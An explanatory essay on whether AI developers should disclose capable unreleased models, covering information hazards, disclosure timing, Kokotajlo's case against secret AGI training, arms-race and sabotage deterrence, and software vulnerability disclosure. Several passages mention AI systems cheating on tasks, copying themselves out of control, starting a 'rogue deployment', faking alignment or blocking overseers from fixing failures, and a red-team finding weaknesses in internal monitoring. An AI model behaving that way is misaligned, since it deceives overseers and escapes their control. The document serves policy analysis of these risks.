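# Whether to Disclose a New, Capable AI System to the Public

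## What can be disclosed about an AI system, to whom and when

Training an AI model ends some time before its launch, so there is commonly a period when nobody outside the company knows about the model, even if it outperforms everything on the market. During that period, the company has to decide what to say about the model, to whom and how soon. A government that learns of the model faces the same choice, as does an employee who thinks the company is keeping quiet for bad reasons. Disclosure here means telling someone outside the developer that a system exists, what it can do, how safe it is or what it has done.

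At that point, the model is a very large file. It contains the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Releasing it means letting outsiders use it, either through a website or paid connection that the company controls or by letting them download the weights. Internal deployment is the company's use of the model for its own work, such as writing code, running experiments or producing training data for the next model, before or without any release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will first use their most advanced future systems internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment more broadly. It includes any model that does "privileged tasks",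 such as AI research or maintaining training infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model, because a narrower definition would miss models that do safety-critical work inside the company and are also on sale.

Outsiders can learn about a released model from customers who try it and complain about it in public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment produces no such signals. It contrasts this with medicine, where companies must send the US drug regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing. Leaks aside, outsiders know about an unreleased AI model only what its developer chooses or is legally required to tell them.

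### How true information can do harm

The case for silence rests largely on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an information hazard, a risk from the spread or possible spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it (*Information Hazards*, 2011). Some of his types apply directly to AI. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and a dangerous model's weights are a fair equivalent. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. The idea of building a bomb from a fission reaction might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to prompt imitators. Even announcing that a model exists can have this effect, because rivals who hear of it no longer have to wonder whether money spent on building one would be wasted.

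Bostrom's attention hazard is easier to overlook. Someone who wants to do damage has many methods to search through, and pointing out the most potent ones shortens the search, even when every fact involved is already public. A developer's list of the most worrying things its model can do shortens the search in the same way.

Secrecy can create hazards too. People who discover a clumsy attempt to suppress information may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, a laboratory caught gagging its staff about a model reveals that the model exists and suggests that it is frightening.

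### The layers of disclosure

Openness about an AI system involves several decisions. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees" and judges its dimensions separately. He considers openness about safety techniques good almost without qualification, and openness about goals and governance generally welcome. He sees openness about capabilities as mixed, and thinks openness about science and code could make the race between developers closer.

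*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out conditions that help explain why the verdicts differ. Publication strengthens an attacker only if the attacker can apply the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. The people who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a result but not skilled enough to have found it. For defenders to benefit, a remedy must also exist and be practical for them to put in place.

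The least a developer can disclose is that the system exists. Knowing this, attackers can decide that the company is worth stealing from and defenders can ask questions, but neither can do much else. Information about the system's capabilities is more useful to both. A hospital that knows what kind of software the system can break into knows what to repair first, but criminals can use the same information to decide where to look for weaknesses.

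Charnock and colleagues divide evidence about safety into evidence about alignment practices, the training that shapes how a model behaves, and evidence about safeguards, the monitors and filters that catch misbehaviour by the model or its users. Disclosing how a model was trained will seldom help an attacker, but disclosing how it is monitored might. Outside experts still need to see the monitors to find their weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

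A company can also disclose incidents, such as a model cheating on its tasks or trying to copy itself out of the company's control. Reports of these incidents let other developers look for the same failure, and the harm from disclosure is mostly to the company's reputation. But Charnock and colleagues worry that a company under pressure to publish facts about its internal governance will avoid scrutinising itself too closely, and this concern seems at least as strong for incidents.

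Methods, meaning the research insights and code behind a model, help different people depending on their resources. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a scientific insight is worth most to strong groups that could almost have reached it themselves, code to weaker groups, and trained weights to people who can't afford training.

The last two layers, access and weights, are forms of release, but they reveal more about a system than any document does. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. A system's level does not by itself determine who can do what with it. *Beyond Release* (2025) observes that a convenient interface can make either an open or a closed model usable by malicious people with few computer skills. For downloadable models, according to *Open-Sourcing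 Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), benefits and risks depend on exactly which components and documents the developer makes public.

Releasing a model's weights is different because the developer cannot take them back. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note that once weights are public, the developer cannot stop copies from circulating or see what people do with them, and users can train the safety behaviour away. The same properties make open weights valuable. Researchers can examine the model without asking permission, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. If the developer instead provides access through its own servers, it can watch for abuse and cut off the abuser, at least in theory.

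### Audiences and timing

A developer can disclose each layer to some people and not to others. Governments can give orders and coordinate defences. Independent evaluators can check the developer's claims. Firms whose products or customers are at risk can fix problems if they hear early enough, which is the idea behind coordinated disclosure. Rivals are rarely intended recipients, but they see whatever is made public, and Charnock and colleagues note that news of a company shifting its computing power towards internal research could push competitors to do the same.

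Their own proposal would give the public a high-level summary and give regulators and evaluators the sensitive details through secure channels or under confidentiality agreements. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, similarly offers its indicators of insider threat mainly for regulators. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) recommends that the US Congress appoint a coordinator to receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them on. In one of its examples, a developer finds before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and the developers use that skill to defend critical infrastructure.

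AI companies have already disclosed systems to evaluators before the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. The public learned of this finding without getting access to the models.

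The dispute over whether to tell the public directly is partly about who should decide. Bostrom describes technocrats who fear that wide debate would inflame people more than inform them, as they think it did over genetically modified crops in Europe, and advocates of direct democracy who think the stakes are too high to leave the decision to programmers, chief executives or government insiders. On either view, a private briefing works when a few recipients can fix the problem alone, but fails when the defence requires millions of people to change a habit. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which a software patch cannot fix.

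A developer can disclose information when training ends, when internal use begins, at release, after an incident or once a fix is in place. Fixed reporting dates are easier to enforce, while reports prompted by events carry more information but rely on the developer to notice the event. Charnock and colleagues propose combining the two, with a report at any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. IAPS proposes a risk report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use.

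The risk of delaying disclosure can be roughly estimated from how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, puts them six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI also reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. An unreleased model may be further ahead. Still, if a developer withholds news of a dangerous skill for most of a year, its first warning to defenders could come at about the same time as a free open-weight model with the same skill.

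Disclosing information too early can also do harm, even when it is meant for defenders. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly 1,000 dollars each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

### Weighing a disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe compare what a disclosure does for attackers with what it does for defenders, and they stress that the answer depends on what one shares, with whom and when. A simplified test in the same spirit would be to disclose an item to an audience at a given time if the expected harm it lets people prevent exceeds the risk it adds.

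For each danger the audience could act against, the expected harm prevented is the probability of the danger, times the size of the harm, times the share of that harm the audience would avert only because of the disclosure. That share is zero if no remedy exists. For each harm that disclosure makes more likely, the marginal risk is the increase in its probability compared with silence, times its size.

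Suppose a laboratory has an unreleased model that can break into the software that runs hospital equipment. If the laboratory stays silent, attacks on hospitals will cost an expected 100 million dollars over the next year, because criminals have their own tools. If it announces that the model exists and describes in general terms what it can do, hospitals will make repairs sooner and avert 30 million dollars of that damage. But the announcement will also raise the chance that someone steals the model by 5 percentage points. A stolen copy would do 200 million dollars of extra damage, so the announcement adds 10 million dollars in expected damage. This is less than the 30 million it averts, so the laboratory should make the announcement.

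Publishing the weights would let every hospital use the model to look for software flaws, which would avert perhaps 50 million in harm. But it would also give criminals a copy they would otherwise have to steal, causing 200 million in harm, so publication isn't justified. Giving access to the dozen firms that write the software might avert 45 million in harm and raise the chance of a leak by 3 percentage points, adding 6 million in expected harm, so that access is justified. A year later, when equally good open-weight models are available elsewhere, publishing the weights might add only 5 million in expected harm and could become justified.

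People disagree about that last step. Marginal risk is always measured against a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes developers using inconsistent ones: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, or a competitor's. Kapoor and colleagues consider the comparison with what already exists essential, since a model that repeats facts about pathogens from the public internet adds little risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if each developer measures against the riskiest model already available, every new model can look safe by itself while the total risk grows past what anyone would have accepted. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that a company can seldom judge a competitor's model or safeguards accurately.

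Shevlane and Dafoe go further, arguing that researchers should ignore both the existing literature and the likelihood that others will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what decision would be good if the whole field adopted it. Ignoring predicted publications seems right, since otherwise each developer could justify publishing by saying that another soon will. But it seems too strict to ignore what is already public, because withholding work now can't undo earlier publication.

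Even a sound baseline goes out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models posed low marginal risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, having found no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at it. Epoch AI's Firefox result makes that judgment a poor guide to a model released now, although it does not show malicious users succeeding either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says more generally that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm may follow.

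Shevlane and Dafoe's test also excludes the non-security benefits of publishing, such as economic growth, scientific progress and civilian control over science. They say these benefits might outweigh a negative result on security. If an item fails the test, the developer has a reason to withhold it, but these benefits may still justify publishing.

### What public awareness protects

People who argue that the public should know about a new system often say that awareness is a protection, which can mean different things. The simplest meaning is that awareness protects the public, which the test above is meant to measure.

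Disclosure also helps keep the developer honest. Others can check its later claims and conduct against what it has published, which matters even if no outsider can do anything about the model itself. But Charnock and colleagues concede that without access to the internal models, nobody can confirm much beyond what the developer chooses to report, and that a developer could understate the risks. They think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record can later embarrass its author. METR's exercise is better support for honesty than that argument, because its evaluators had access to the models.

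The remaining sense is protection of the system itself, on the theory that a model many people know about is harder for its owner or a state to shut down, seize or alter quietly. There is little support for this. Bostrom comes closest to addressing it, but he argues that openness about capabilities might make nationalisation more likely, because it would show a government exactly when and where to intervene. Openness about science and code might make it less likely, because more groups would share in development and a state would have less to take. Publishing the weights would protect a system from being switched off more reliably than any publicity, since nobody can recall the copies, but for a dangerous model it is also the disclosure that puts the public at most risk.

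## The argument over building advanced AI in secret

A company can keep a model's weights private and still tell the public that the model exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, expects companies to hide even the existence of their most important models. In the AI Futures Project's April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argues that this would be wrong. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he sees a good chance that someone will train one by the end of the decade.

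### Why the silence might lengthen

Kokotajlo guesses that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He offers no data for this, and some of that time presumably goes to finishing and testing a product. He worries that the leaders of an AGI project will deliberately extend this gap while using the system to automate their own research and build stronger systems. He expects them to fear a public backlash and to fear that competitors who hear the news will race harder. Privately, they may also fear that someone will slow them down or shut them down.

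Secrecy should also get easier to maintain. Kokotajlo mentions two Google projects that became public against the company's wishes, Dragonfly (a censored search engine for China) and Maven (image analysis for the Pentagon). He expects an AGI project to involve fewer people, because AI will do much of the research. If each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, a leak is practically certain when 1,000 people know, but the chance falls to about 26 per cent when 30 do.

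Kokotajlo grants that concealment would be hard if training an AGI required millions of conversations with customers. A company that has to raise billions of dollars also needs something to show investors. Data centres are too big to hide, although from the outside one running a secret model looks much like one serving customers.

### A few dozen judges

If the secret holds, Kokotajlo expects that only a few dozen people will be assigned to find out whether the system is trustworthy. He expects a similarly small group of company leaders and some officials from the US executive branch to read their reports and decide which worries to act on. He lists some questions they would face. Should the AI side with the company or the government if the two conflict? Is it only pretending to have the goals its makers wanted? Should they redesign it so that they can monitor its thinking, if that takes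 time and money and makes it less capable?

He includes the White House for a cynical reason. Even project leaders with the worst intentions would want the president on their side. If they tell him nothing and an employee blows the whistle, he may shut the project down. But if they have already told him that the technology is dangerous and must stay out of Chinese hands, he will see the whistleblower as a traitor.

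Kokotajlo predicts two harms from this arrangement. One is that the group ends up with a misaligned system, whose goals differ from those its makers intended, and believes that it is aligned. He distinguishes ordinary alignment failures, which people can find and fix, from failures that lead the system to stop people finding and fixing them. Once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers, a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic. He expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few. In a footnote he puts his chance of what seems to be full alignment at about 35 per cent, but his other figures add up to only 60 and include a "type 6" that he never defines, so the numbers are best read as a rough impression.

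The other harm is concentrated power, which arises even if the system does exactly what its owners want.

In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom gives a reason to expect a small group to misjudge safety in particular. Developers get much more objective feedback about what their AI can do than about whether it is safe, so optimism is more likely to distort their view of its safety. Outsiders could correct this, and they may also care more about safety, because everyone benefits from it while the developer gains most from performance. Bostrom allows that an exceptionally altruistic developer might do better without outsiders, but adds that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are.

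A project can get outside criticism without telling the public. METR has already examined unreleased models at four companies, and a few dozen good evaluators under confidentiality agreements might supply most of the criticism that a closed project lacks. Kokotajlo doubts that the people in charge would invite enough of them, since each extra expert is another possible leak. METR's access doesn't refute him, because he is predicting how people would behave under pressure and companies granted that access in calmer conditions.

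### What Kokotajlo wants companies to promise

Kokotajlo doesn't want companies to publish the weights. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and to be able to criticise the people making the decisions, and he wants scientists to be able to study the systems, while terrorists still have no copy. He would start by getting chief executives to state that training AGI in secret, if it proves possible, would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Voluntary commitments or regulation would then make the promise hard to break unnoticed. (Governments have since made some reporting compulsory, as a later section describes.) He gives three examples:

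- Once its models reach a set score on certain tests, the company publishes its best internal results on every capability of interest and keeps them current.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers get access to every model the company still uses internally, under heavy monitoring, so that they can attack the models and do alignment research.
- The company publishes a safety case, a document explaining why it thinks it is not endangering the public, and keeps it up to date. The public can comment, and employees can criticise it on social media without asking permission.

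He estimates that measures like these would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to checking safety cases, looking for misalignment and doing alignment research. A headcount gives a similar result. If 30 people would otherwise do the work, 10,000 researchers would be about 330 times as many. But most of them would have other jobs. If each gave one working day a month, they would equal about 500 full-time people, or 17 times the original 30. They would also know less than the insiders about how the company trained the model. The gain would still be large, but near the bottom of his range.

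The access is also the part most likely to help rival companies. Some of the ten thousand people will have ties to rivals, and a rival can learn a good deal from a model's answers, including by training its own model on them. Monitoring should catch someone asking for help with a pathogen more easily than someone taking notes for a competitor. Published test scores reveal less, but a company that wanted to delay the first report could choose not to run the tests that trigger it.

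### How openness could tighten a race

Kokotajlo once thought the opposite, that openness would produce an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI aggressively to seize power. Bostrom's paper explains how that could happen. He considers two problems that come with extremely advanced AI. What he calls the control problem is getting the AI to do what its designers intend, and what he calls the political problem is getting whoever holds it to use it for the common good.

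If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. Suppose part of the safety work on an AI takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can stop to do it, but one with a two-month lead would lose that lead to someone less careful. Safety measures that reduce performance raise the same problem. If the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer far ahead of the others can use it without losing the lead. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

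This argument is mainly about sharing science and code, which would mostly stay private under Kokotajlo's commitments. Like Kokotajlo, Bostrom wants outsiders to contribute to a project's safety research and supervise its plans, provided this doesn't reveal too much sensitive information.

In a footnote, Bostrom cites a simple model he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which developers who know more about each other's capabilities race harder and are less likely to solve the control problem, even if the information doesn't help them design an AI. This is probably because learning that a rival is close behind gives a developer a motive to skimp on safety. But Bostrom also expects openness about capabilities to give societies more time to plan and to direct money towards safety where it is most needed. He judges wider foresight to be positive on balance for the political problem,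 though without much confidence.

He also points out that whatever a developer publishes long before advanced AI arrives will have spread by then anyway, so a project could be open early and close up later. But if a company can withdraw its openness at the decisive moment, that openness is worthless as a promise to share the benefits. Kokotajlo proposes nearly the opposite timing, with commitments that start to bind as the system becomes powerful.

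### Whether rivals would race anyway

Kokotajlo changed his mind largely because he came to think that rivals will race "pretty much as hard as they can" anyway, so an announcement can't speed them up by much, and a serious slowdown would take international coordination.

Evidence supports at least the weaker claim that many people want to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Governments also talk about a race. The title of the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan includes the phrase "Winning the Race".

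In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) deny that a race to AGI is under way. They define racing as developing AI mainly to reach AGI before others do, so a company can work very fast for commercial reasons without racing. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, goes further and argues that competition in AI has no finish line.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country gets more by racing whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if neither raced. In this game, Kokotajlo is right that an announcement changes nothing, because both countries are already racing.

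But they think this picture understates the dangers of racing, which fall on the winner too. Suppose those dangers cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. A country now does better to hold back if the other holds back, but it still does better to race if the other races. Each side's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so news about the other side becomes important. A surprise announcement of AGI could persuade a cautious government that it has to race. Evidence that a developer has stopped to do safety work, or a credible account of what the developer doesn't have, could persuade it to hold back.

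"As hard as they can" is therefore too strong as a general claim. It may be nearly true of the two or three leading companies, which already spend as much as they can raise, although OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work for safety reasons in 2026. It is less convincing for companies further back, and for governments and investors that have not yet decided how much to spend. Proof that AGI is possible would be very valuable to them. Staying silent also has a drawback. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing promotes secrecy, which makes robust public debate about the risks harder.

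### The Manhattan Project comparison

Kokotajlo's other reason is that foreign governments, especially China's, will find out anyway. He compares an AGI project with the Manhattan Project. He says its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, so Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. (Officials did brief a few congressional leaders in 1944.) Secrecy protects little if it keeps a country's own legislature ignorant but not its main adversary. Much of what Kokotajlo wants published would either be known to Chinese intelligence already or, like the reasoning in a safety case, be no help in building a faster model.

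The comparison is weaker for other rivals. Soviet intelligence had agents inside the Manhattan Project, but a smaller AI company has nothing comparable inside OpenAI, even if it hires former employees and hears the same rumours as everyone else. Such a company would learn more from publication than Beijing would. A secret can also still protect a lead after it leaks to an adversary. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans.

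Spies may not be able to judge an AI project's progress well, either. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will know how far their rivals have got and will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but a project whose AI had become good enough to automate research might look unchanged from abroad, with the same buildings using the same electricity.

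Kokotajlo also recalls that some of the project's physicists feared the first test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. He is sure that an AGI project will have arguments with similar stakes, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. This difference helps his case, because a small secret group could plausibly settle the question about the atmosphere with well-tested physics. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a large neural network will acquire in training, and as Kokotajlo observes, even rocket engineers with detailed simulations keep losing rockets. Before the bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit on the chance of catastrophe he would accept. An AGI project could adopt a similar limit, but it would have no reliable way to work out whether its own risk was below that limit.

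In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The best-known objection is that an adversary would see the project and attack it.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) develop this objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival use AI to gain lasting dominance. It would sabotage the rival's project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with physical attacks on data centres. Expecting this, each side would refrain from seeking dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

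A developer could take this as a reason for secrecy, since a rival that attacks projects it sees nearing dominance is less likely to attack one it can't see. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also think that preventive war becomes less likely if adversaries are unsure whether AI can deliver such dominance, or whether the United States is on course to get it. A boastful capability report would remove some of that uncertainty.

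Hendrycks and his co-authors draw the opposite conclusion, because they don't believe a project of this size could stay hidden from a superpower. They favour transparency and inspections so that a rival doesn't attack by mistake. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that states will spy on each other's AI projects in any case.

The choice depends on whether a rival is more likely to sabotage a hidden project or a declared one. Suppose the rival would discover a hidden project 80 per cent of the time and, having discovered it, would assume the worst and sabotage it half the time. Hiding the project then carries a 40 per cent risk of sabotage. Declaring it would be safer if the rival would sabotage a declared project less than 40 per cent of the time, which might be true if inspectors can confirm that the project is not a bid for dominance.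 If the rival would discover a hidden project only 20 per cent of the time, the risk from hiding it falls to 10 per cent, and disclosure would have to reassure the rival enough to bring the risk below that.

Critics of MAIM have focused on how well states can observe each other. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that security at AGI projects would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for other countries to see progress and interfere with it. Other countries can probably see a lot while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that nobody has defined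 which developments would justify an attack, that sabotage might not stop a rival's progress, and that each side's calculations would be volatile because the stakes are immense and so much is uncertain. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is also pessimistic.

These objections are reasons not to rely on sabotage to keep the peace, but a state may attempt sabotage whether or not it would work. If states can't see each other's AI projects clearly, a secret project becomes more attractive to its owners, because it is more likely to survive, and more alarming to everyone else. Patell and Guest explain that an adversary is hard to reassure because it would have to believe both that the American systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no highly capable systems it doesn't know about. Proving that no secret model exists might require tracking large amounts of computing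 power across the country to rule out hidden data centres.

This is a problem for private companies as well as the government. Patell and Guest quote research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If a company today hid a far more capable system, a foreign government could easily take it for a state secret.

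Other researchers would rather reduce the motive to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience. A country that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to strike first, so disclosing the breakthrough to that country is less dangerous.

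It is unclear how much weight any of this deserves. Patell and Guest report that experts differ enormously on how likely preventive conflict is, and that Hendrycks and his colleagues are among those who think it most likely. They also report that lasting dominance through AI may be technically impossible. The sabotage argument also concerns disclosure to rival governments rather than to the public, which is Kokotajlo's concern. Two governments could inspect each other's data centres for years without telling their own citizens anything.

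### Power in a few hands

Citizens have their own reason to want to know about a secret AGI. Kokotajlo points out that if it obeys its owners, a tiny group could instruct it to help them take over the US government and later the world. He hopes they would hand power back democratically, but he can also imagine smaller temptations. Leaders who took reckless risks along the way might fear being tried for them after giving up control, and might ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

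He used to think good people could keep AGI from bad people by building it first. He now expects conditions chaotic enough to tempt good people too. Patell and Guest describe a similar difficulty between countries, which they call the type shift problem. A government may sincerely intend to behave well, but its officials change, and those who stay may want different things once domination is within reach. Their past conduct is weak evidence because none of them has held that much power. The same doubt applies to a chief executive who promises to share the benefits of AGI.

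Secrecy also affects who is likely to build advanced AI first. In a toy model that Bostrom calls too simple to be realistic, ideas occur to researchers at a steady rate *r* per year. A team of *n* people working for *y* years finds any particular idea with probability 1 − e^(−rny). If an AI requires *k* ideas, the team's chance of finding them all is that probability raised to the power *k*. If *ry* = 0.1 and *k* = 3, one person working alone has about a 0.09 per cent chance of finding all three ideas. Ten people who share their ideas have about a 25 per cent chance, nearly 300 times as good. Large organisations therefore have an overwhelming advantage when every team has to discover everything for itself. If two of the three ideas are public, the ten people are only about 6.6 times as likely as the person working alone to find the last one.

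Open science spreads the chance of winning more widely, but it also makes it more likely that a handful of unknown people will add the last idea and take control of the future. Bostrom thinks which effect matters more depends on whether computing power or ideas are in short supply. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman warn that a race to superintelligence could undermine liberal democracy and increase the risks of war and loss of control, as summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*.

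Kokotajlo admits that his commitments would leave the decisions with the small group. But they would bring more people into the debate and give everyone else a chance to notice a seizure of power before it was complete. For that purpose, telling the government in confidence is a poor substitute for telling the public. If the president already supports the project, a confidential report to the White House reaches someone with a reason to suppress it. A public report would also reach Congress, the courts, the press and voters.

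Leaders determined to seize power would break the commitments, but to do so they would have to stop publishing test scores that outsiders had come to expect and cut off thousands of researchers. Their own employees would also know which promise they had broken.

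## Software flaws: Meltdown, Spectre and EternalBlue

People who look for flaws in software have argued for decades about when to tell the public about dangerous ones. Someone who finds a way into millions of computers has to decide whom to warn and how soon. The vendor (the company or project that makes the software) can usually remove the flaw with corrected code, called a patch, but anyone who knows about the flaw can exploit it until users install the patch.

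### Full disclosure, silence and the deadline

Supporters of full disclosure publish a flaw as soon as they find it. They argue that attackers may know about it already, that users can at least switch off the affected product, and that vendors fix embarrassing problems first. Supporters of silence think that most attackers don't know about the flaw and that publishing it would alert them to it.

The compromise is coordinated disclosure, which Manion described to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) as reporting a flaw privately to the vendor or a coordinator, working together on a fix, and then informing the public. Manion worked at CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that has coordinated such reports for 30 years. He warned that announcing a problem without a defence gives attackers an advantage.

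Under traditional disclosure, the vendor decides when the public learns of a flaw. Google's researchers worked that way for over a decade. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team that looks for flaws, reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Such delays are to be expected, because the vendor loses little by waiting. Fixing a flaw takes engineers away from other work, while the harm from leaving it falls on customers who don't know it exists.

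A deadline pressures the vendor to fix a flaw quickly. Project Zero gives vendors 90 days. If they release a fix in that time, it publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If they don't, it publishes at the deadline, and customers can see that the vendor is to blame for the lack of a fix. A vendor that commits to releasing a fix within 14 days after the deadline can get an extension. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has only seven days to fix it.

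By July 2025 Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws under this policy and had disclosed 95 of them, or 4.5 per cent, before users had a patch. Of the 1,927 flaws counted since it began offering 14-day extensions in 2015, vendors had fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The number of fixes in those two weeks suggests that vendors work to the deadline. But Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so some of its success may come from delaying fixes for flaws that others reported.

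Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) provide more independent evidence in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, and compared how quickly vendors released patches before and after disclosure. After disclosure, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor's chance of finishing a patch on any day rose from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent, the median time to a patch would fall from about 69 days to about 27. The flaws were not disclosed at random, so some of this difference may reflect which flaws became public, but the direction agrees with Google's experience.

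The effect of disclosure on attackers is more disputed. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws has a neutral short-term effect, because turning one of its reports into a reliable attack takes a lot of work. Attackers skilled enough to do that work could usually find another way in.

Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, reported a result that seems to contradict this. They searched Symantec's records of files downloaded to 11 million computers to see whether files known to exploit particular flaws had circulated before the flaws were disclosed. They found 18 flaws that had been attacked before disclosure, including 11 for which such attacks were previously unknown. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

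Both sides can use these numbers. The 312 days show that people who have already found a flaw can exploit it while it stays secret, and the growth afterwards shows how many more people attack once they know about it. The result also contradicts Project Zero less than it seems to, because Bilge and Dumitraş studied flaws for which someone had already built a working attack that others could copy, while a typical Project Zero report describes one part of an attack that nobody has assembled. The sample also excludes flaws that attackers never used, and a count of attacks doesn't show how many succeeded against users who had installed a patch.

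### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing flaws early. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). The public learns that the flaw exists but gets no technical details until later. The 90-day deadline stays the same.

The announcement is mainly for companies between the vendor and the user. After a chip maker finishes a fix, a phone maker may take months to pass it on. Willis calls this delay the upstream patch gap, and hopes that phone makers who know a fix is coming will ask for it.

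Willis says the announcement will not help attackers, because until the deadline Project Zero withholds anything it believes would materially help them find the flaw. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the change. One reason for doubt is that attackers can learn where to look even from a bare announcement, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. By early November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these announcements, showed nine reports sent to Apple on a single day, mostly about software that handles images. Together they suggest a part of the system worth searching, which one report alone would hardly do, especially to someone with an AI tool that can search with little effort.

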